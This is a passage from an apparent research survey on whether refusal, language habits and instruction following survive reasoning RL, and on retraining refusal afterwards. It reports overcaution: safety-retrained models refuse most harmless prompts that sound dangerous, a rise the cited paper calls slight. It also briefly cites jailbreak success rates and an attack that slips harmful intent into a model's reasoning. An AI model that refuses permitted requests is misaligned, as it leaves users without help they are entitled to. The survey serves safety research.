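Switching a model's thinking on and off shows the effect of reasoning without changing the weights. Yan and colleagues did this with four Qwen3 models, and all four gave harmful answers more often with thinking on. The smallest increase was from 9.8% to 15.7%, and the largest was from 7.6% to 23.1%. Yin and colleagues likewise saw more refusals when they cut the thinking short. Some of the safety gap between reasoning and chat models may therefore come from reasoning at the time of the request rather than from erosion during training.

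### Mathematics, code and agent training

If closeness to reasoning matters, different kinds of reasoning RL should affect different behaviors. Cho and colleagues tested two models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on mathematics and one on code. On all five sets of prompts, a model that scores harm from 0 to 4 rated the code model's answers less harmful than the original's, but a yes-or-no classifier flagged slightly more of them as harmful. The mathematics model had mixed results on both measures.

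The differences are small, and another group trained the code model with its own recipe, so this comparison can't show that coding RL is safer. Cheng and colleagues found that adding coding problems to mathematics RL reduced the loss of refusals but worsened instruction following. By the similar-prompts measure, coding RL should have its largest effect on requests for malicious software, but neither study reports results for those requests separately.

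Agent training is harder to place. Its tasks involve tools and many steps, and a refusal or a request for permission can directly prevent the agent from finishing. If erosion depends on how a behavior affects accuracy, these behaviors should erode more in agent training than in mathematics training. There seems to be no published comparison of the same trained-in behaviors after training one model separately on mathematics, code and agent tasks.

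### Which meaning fits which behavior

The cases below show where the predictions succeed and fail. They do not cover shared weights and directions because no one has measured those for these behaviors before and after RL.

| Result after RL | Effect on accuracy | Similar prompts | Use of the thinking section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen dropped Korean when its training included harder problems | Fits | Fits | Fits |
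| Qwen kept Korean when it trained only on easier problems | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Qwen said "I don't know" less often to unanswerable word problems | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Refusals of harmful requests fell slightly | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| A preference for America faded more than one for certain cheeses | Does not fit | Does not fit | Unclear |

The two Korean runs are the most informative pair. In both, the model used Korean in its reasoning and on the training problems, so prompt similarity and use of the thinking section both predict a change in each run. The model switched to English only in the run with harder problems, where it also became much more accurate.

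The effect on accuracy and the use of the thinking section may be part of the same process. RL reinforces a style of reasoning because it solves more problems, and the model may then use that style when it considers a harmful request. This would explain how refusals can weaken even when no training problem calls for a refusal. If so, a habit that needs no deliberation, such as stating the model's name, should be more likely to survive.

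This explanation has little direct support from RL, because the best evidence on reasoning style comes from imitation. It also doesn't explain why the preference for America faded. In that case, competition with the original model's even-handedness may matter more than closeness to reasoning.

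## Behaviors rewarded during reasoning RL or retrained after it

If the check for correct answers ignores a behavior, developers can keep it by rewarding it alongside correct answers during reasoning RL, or by training it in again afterwards. In either case, testing only the finished model can't reveal whether the behavior would have lasted on its own. Developers would also need to test a control run trained without the extra reward, or a checkpoint from before the retraining.

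Nvidia's staged training comes closest to such a test. Chat quality and instruction following barely changed during its mathematics and coding RL, but the published results for each stage do not cover refusal.

### How a mixed reward is assembled

The simplest method adds a second score to each attempt, as DeepSeek did with its language reward, but the two scores can conflict. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave a score of −1 to any mathematics attempt that switched languages in its reasoning. The same penalty made the model worse at programming. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard programming problem fail, and four of them mix languages. The four single-language failures score 0 and the others −1, so GRPO gives the single-language failures an advantage of +1 and makes those wrong programs more likely. The team therefore gave language mixing a score of 0 in the coding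 stage, so that all eight attempts would score the same.

Another method makes one score conditional on the other. To train its dedicated thinking models to follow explicit instructions, Nvidia used

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{sigmoid}(\hat{R}_i) & \text{if the response meets the constraints} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{R}_i$ is a reward model's quality score, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. A compliant response of average quality gets a reward of 1.5, and one a standard deviation better gets about 1.73. A response that breaks a constraint gets no reward, whatever its quality. The quality score discourages the compliant but empty answers described earlier.

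*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains refusal with RL using three scores. The method labels each prompt harmful or harmless and tells the model to assess the prompt's safety before answering. A format score rewards putting that assessment in the required tags. A refusal score is added for refusing harmful prompts and subtracted for refusing harmless ones. The third score is a bonus for answering a harmless prompt if a reward model rates the answer above the group's average. If the format and refusal scores both have a weight of 1, a correctly formatted refusal earns 2 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, while a correctly formatted answer to a harmless prompt earns 1 plus any bonus.

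Developers can also use different graders for different prompts, as the Allen Institute did when it combined automatic checks with a judge model for Olmo 3.

### How much of the training carries the extra reward

Chat prompts make up about a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's RL, and instruction prompts make up more than a quarter. Ettinger and colleagues did not divide advantages by each group's standard deviation, so prompts whose scores vary more have a larger effect, and these shares do not directly measure influence. If half the attempts at a mathematics problem are right, their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a judge's scores for a chat prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, the advantages for that prompt are about a fifth as large.

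The published stage results also do not show how much the extra rewards reduced Olmo 3's accuracy. The model's mathematics scores rose throughout RL, but they might have risen further without the chat and instruction prompts.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on different mixes of chat and mathematics prompts, with 5,000 prompts in each run. Training only on chat gave scores of 61.2 and 79.4 on two open-ended tests. When half the prompts were mathematics problems with an answer check, the first score fell to 46.5 but the second only to 76.3. On one set of problems with checkable answers, the mixed run scored 81.0 and the chat-only run 79.2. Because these runs started from a base model, they show how well a model learns a behavior, not how well it keeps one it already has.

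The effect on accuracy varies with the behavior. In the experiments described earlier, adding unanswerable problems lowered mathematics scores, while adding personas did not. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier family of Allen Institute models, describes training the 13-billion-parameter model with a first RL round that mixed mathematics with checkable instructions. After that round, the model scored lower on grade-school problems than the team expected. The team ran more RL, ending with a round on mathematics alone, and the scores rose.

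AlphaAlign also had uneven results. In fewer than 200 RL steps, it cut the success rate of one set of disguised harmful requests from 27.1% to 0.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 2.9 points in that model and by 4.4 in a smaller Qwen model but fell by 8.3 in Llama 3.2 3B, so the paper's claim that mathematical reasoning improves is true of only two of its three models. The two smaller models answered slightly more harmless questions after training, while the share answered by the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 96.3% to 93.1%.

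### Preference training before mathematics and code

Running the training stages one at a time makes it easier to see which behaviors survive. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, placed this training after preference training and reported that performance on other tasks held up. Nvidia extended the sequence and published scores after every stage.

Wang, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with SFT, then RLHF, then RL for instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. Each stage continued from the previous checkpoint, and none used a KL penalty. One of the three models, called "unified", can answer with or without a thinking section, while the other two always include one.

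| Test and model | SFT | RLHF | Instruction RL | Math RL | Code RL | Software RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard, 8B unified | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| ArenaHard, 8B thinking | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| ArenaHard, 14B thinking | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| IFEval, 8B unified | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| IFEval, 8B thinking | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
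| IFEval, 14B thinking | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025, 8B thinking | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |

RLHF raised the ArenaHard scores by 16 to 20 points. Over the last three stages, which rewarded mathematics and code, the scores fell by only 0.1 to 0.7 points, and IFEval scores changed by at most 0.6 points. The 8-billion-parameter thinking model is the best test of the three models because it also improved a lot at mathematics, gaining 9.1 points on AIME. Its ArenaHard score dropped by 2.3 points during mathematics RL and then regained most of the loss.

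The instruction stage hurt chat quality more than the mathematics and coding stages did. ArenaHard scores fell by 2.1 to 3.6 points, even though the team had tried to prevent this. It used the conditional reward described above for the thinking models, and it trained instruction following in the unified model only with thinking turned off. In early experiments, a plain constraint check had hurt chat quality more. These results lend some support to the earlier suggestion that the instruction reward lowered Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score, although the two developers used different chat tests.

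Instruction following, as measured by IFEval, also clearly eroded before later training restored it. RLHF cut the unified model's score from 70.8 to 50.1, and the next stage raised it to 90.4. The drop occurred before mathematics RL began.

These results are a limited test of whether behaviors survive reasoning RL. The mathematics stage for the 8-billion-parameter models lasted roughly 300 to 600 steps, or about 300,000 to 600,000 attempts, around a tenth of R1-Zero's training. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute most of the small differences to measurement noise and the choice of checkpoints. Choosing checkpoints that score well across benchmarks could hide some erosion. Better reasoning could also raise ArenaHard scores and mask a decline in conversational style.

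The team gives two reasons why so little was lost. In RL, the model keeps producing its old behaviors while they remain useful, and the rewards for chat, mathematics and code all favor accurate, concise answers. Neither reason extends easily to refusing harmful requests. The stage tables contain no test of refusal, so they don't show whether it would hold up as well as chat quality did.

### Restoring what earlier stages wore down

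Nvidia changed the order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* to put instruction RL first, because instruction RL harms chat quality, while the new version of RLHF has almost no effect on instruction following. The developers conclude that the best order depends on the model and its data. They also report that training in stages does not fully prevent drift as the number of tasks grows.

Their remedy is to distill the model from its own earlier checkpoints. They pick a teacher for each area, and the current model writes a response. Each token $y_t$ then gets the advantage

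$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{current}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the response so far. If the teacher would have chosen a token with probability 0.6 and the current model with 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, and the token becomes more likely. Unlike in GRPO, every token gets its own score.

The teacher for mathematics was the SFT checkpoint, taken before any RL. Mathematical ability had apparently declined during the first RL stages, which the developers link to shorter reasoning. In a chat comparison, 52 steps of this distillation raised the creative writing score from 40.6 to 71.0, while ordinary RLHF took 160 steps to reach 71.2.

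The method recovers lost behavior efficiently, but it makes it harder to study which behaviors survive. The finished model scores 82.9 on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, almost the same as the 83.1 reported for the instruction stage. One of the distillation teachers came from the early instruction and tool-use stages, so part of that score may be due to retraining.

### Retraining refusal with a few thousand examples

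Other developers don't change the reasoning training and instead train the model to refuse afterwards. The best-documented attempts start from DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned by imitation rather than RL and either lost their refusals in the process or never had many.

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 harmful requests and instructed it to look for risks while thinking and refuse if they were obvious. They discarded answers that did not clearly refuse, which left 10,000 examples with plain requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks, and fine-tuned five distilled models on this set for one pass. Results on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, show both the benefit and the side effect of this training. The last column averages four tests of mathematics, science and programming.

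| Model size | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Change in reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5 → 85.5 | 18.0 → 72.0 | −1.9 |
| 7 billion | 35.5 → 98.0 | 8.4 → 88.8 | −1.0 |
| 8 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 6.8 → 35.6 | −0.8 |
| 14 billion | 24.5 → 87.0 | 4.8 → 23.6 | +1.2 |
| 32 billion | 26.5 → 81.0 | 4.8 → 18.8 | −1.1 |

The paper calls the rise in needless refusals slight, which does not fit these figures. The 7-billion-parameter model refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous. Even the largest model declined to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" The training set contained no harmless questions, so it gave the models no examples of when not to refuse.

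The claim that reasoning did not suffer is closer to the truth. Every model improved on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common misconceptions, and most models' published averages rose only because they include it. Without it, scores fell by about 0.7 points on average, and programming scores fell in all five models.

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) retrained five distilled models for safety using only 1,000 examples. The team collected about 41,000 harmful requests and had R1 reason about each one using a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the responses, and only those with full marks on all three criteria were eligible for the final set. After five passes through the examples, the models' average safety score rose by 40.0 points, while their average reasoning score fell by 1.1. The 32-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 68.4% to 96.1%, above the 88.0%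 of Qwen's own chat model of that size. Retraining can thus make a finished reasoning model safer than an ordinary chat model, even if imitation had stripped most of its refusals.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on SafeChain, an older set of 40,000 examples, brought the two smallest models to about 71% safety, while STAR-1 brought them to 90% and 93%. Removing the thinking sections from the examples lowered safety in three models by an average of 18.5 points. This fits the earlier evidence that a reasoning model's thinking determines many of its refusals.

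STAR-1 also caused needless refusals. Adding 915 harmless questions that resembled the harmful ones raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 68.9% to 78.1% in two models. Their safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, so they also became somewhat less likely to refuse harmful prompts.

### Whether retraining costs reasoning ability

*Safety Tax* (2025) studied the same two steps, reasoning training followed by safety training, and reached a less favorable conclusion. The safety training restored safety but made the model worse at reasoning. Sun and colleagues define this tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model just before safety training, so it doesn't measure how much refusal the reasoning training removed.

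Zhang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the tax to the format of older safety data, whose short, direct refusals, unlike R1's own reasoning, clash with the long reasoning these models have learned. But training on examples with reasoning can also lower math scores. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested STAR-1 on three models. The AIME 2024 score fell from 51.9% to 49.0% in a distilled Qwen model, rose from 44.4% to 47.1% in a distilled Llama model, and fell from 60.0% to 46.0% in Qwen3-8B, which is not one of DeepSeek's distilled models.

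R1 generated the STAR-1 examples, so they resemble what its distilled models already produce. They probably resemble Qwen3-8B's output less. If so, Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training on text unlike a model's own output causes more forgetting would explain why the tax is small in some studies and large in others. However, the retest comes from a team promoting a rival method and covers only one model outside the R1 family.

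*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites two other ways to reduce the tax. In one study, safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. Another method freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

### Retraining refusal with RL

Self-ReSET trains the model on its own mistakes instead of borrowed examples. A second model monitors the reasoning as it is generated and flags the point where it becomes unsafe. The method cuts the reasoning there, stores the fragment, and later makes the model being trained continue from it. The reward is 1 if the final answer is safe and, for harmless requests, isn't a refusal. Otherwise, it is 0. The training used 1,500 harmful prompts, 1,500 harmless prompts, and no mathematics.

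| Model | Safe on plain harmful requests (%) | Safe on disguised requests (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 7B | 40.1 → 97.5 | 48.1 → 91.3 | 91.2 → 96.4 | 51.9 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama, 8B | 51.4 → 98.0 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 96.4 → 98.4 | 44.4 → 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 → 100.0 | 56.0 → 95.1 | 98.8 → 96.4 | 60.0 → 62.3 |

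Ordinary RL with the same kind of reward did nearly as well on plain requests, scoring 95.6% in the distilled Qwen model, but it scored only 70.5% on disguised ones. Practice at recovering from unsafe reasoning therefore helped mainly against disguised requests. Even with this practice, the two distilled models stayed safe only 23.5% and 37% of the time against an attack that gradually slips harmful intent into the model's reasoning.

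This also tests whether mathematical ability survives training aimed at something else. It held up through RL that never rewarded it, but SFT on STAR-1 damaged it badly in Qwen3-8B, as the earlier comparisons of RL and SFT would predict.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Recent reports on open models describe the extra rewards in some detail. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, separates RL with checkable answers from RL on preferences. Programs check logic, code and whether responses follow explicit instructions, while a model checks science and mathematics answers. For open-ended requests, another reasoning model estimates how likely each response is to beat a fixed reference response. These descriptions show which behaviors were rewarded, but not what would have happened to them without the reward.

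*Nemotron-Cascade 2* identifies the training stages that conflict and the checkpoints used to repair the losses. Its SFT data included about 4,000 examples of refusing unsafe requests, compared with about 4.4 million samples of competition mathematics. Its benchmarks cover mathematics, code, knowledge, chat, instructions, long documents, agent tasks and languages, but not refusal. Running the same refusal test on the checkpoints from each stage would show whether the refusal behavior taught by those examples survived the later RL.
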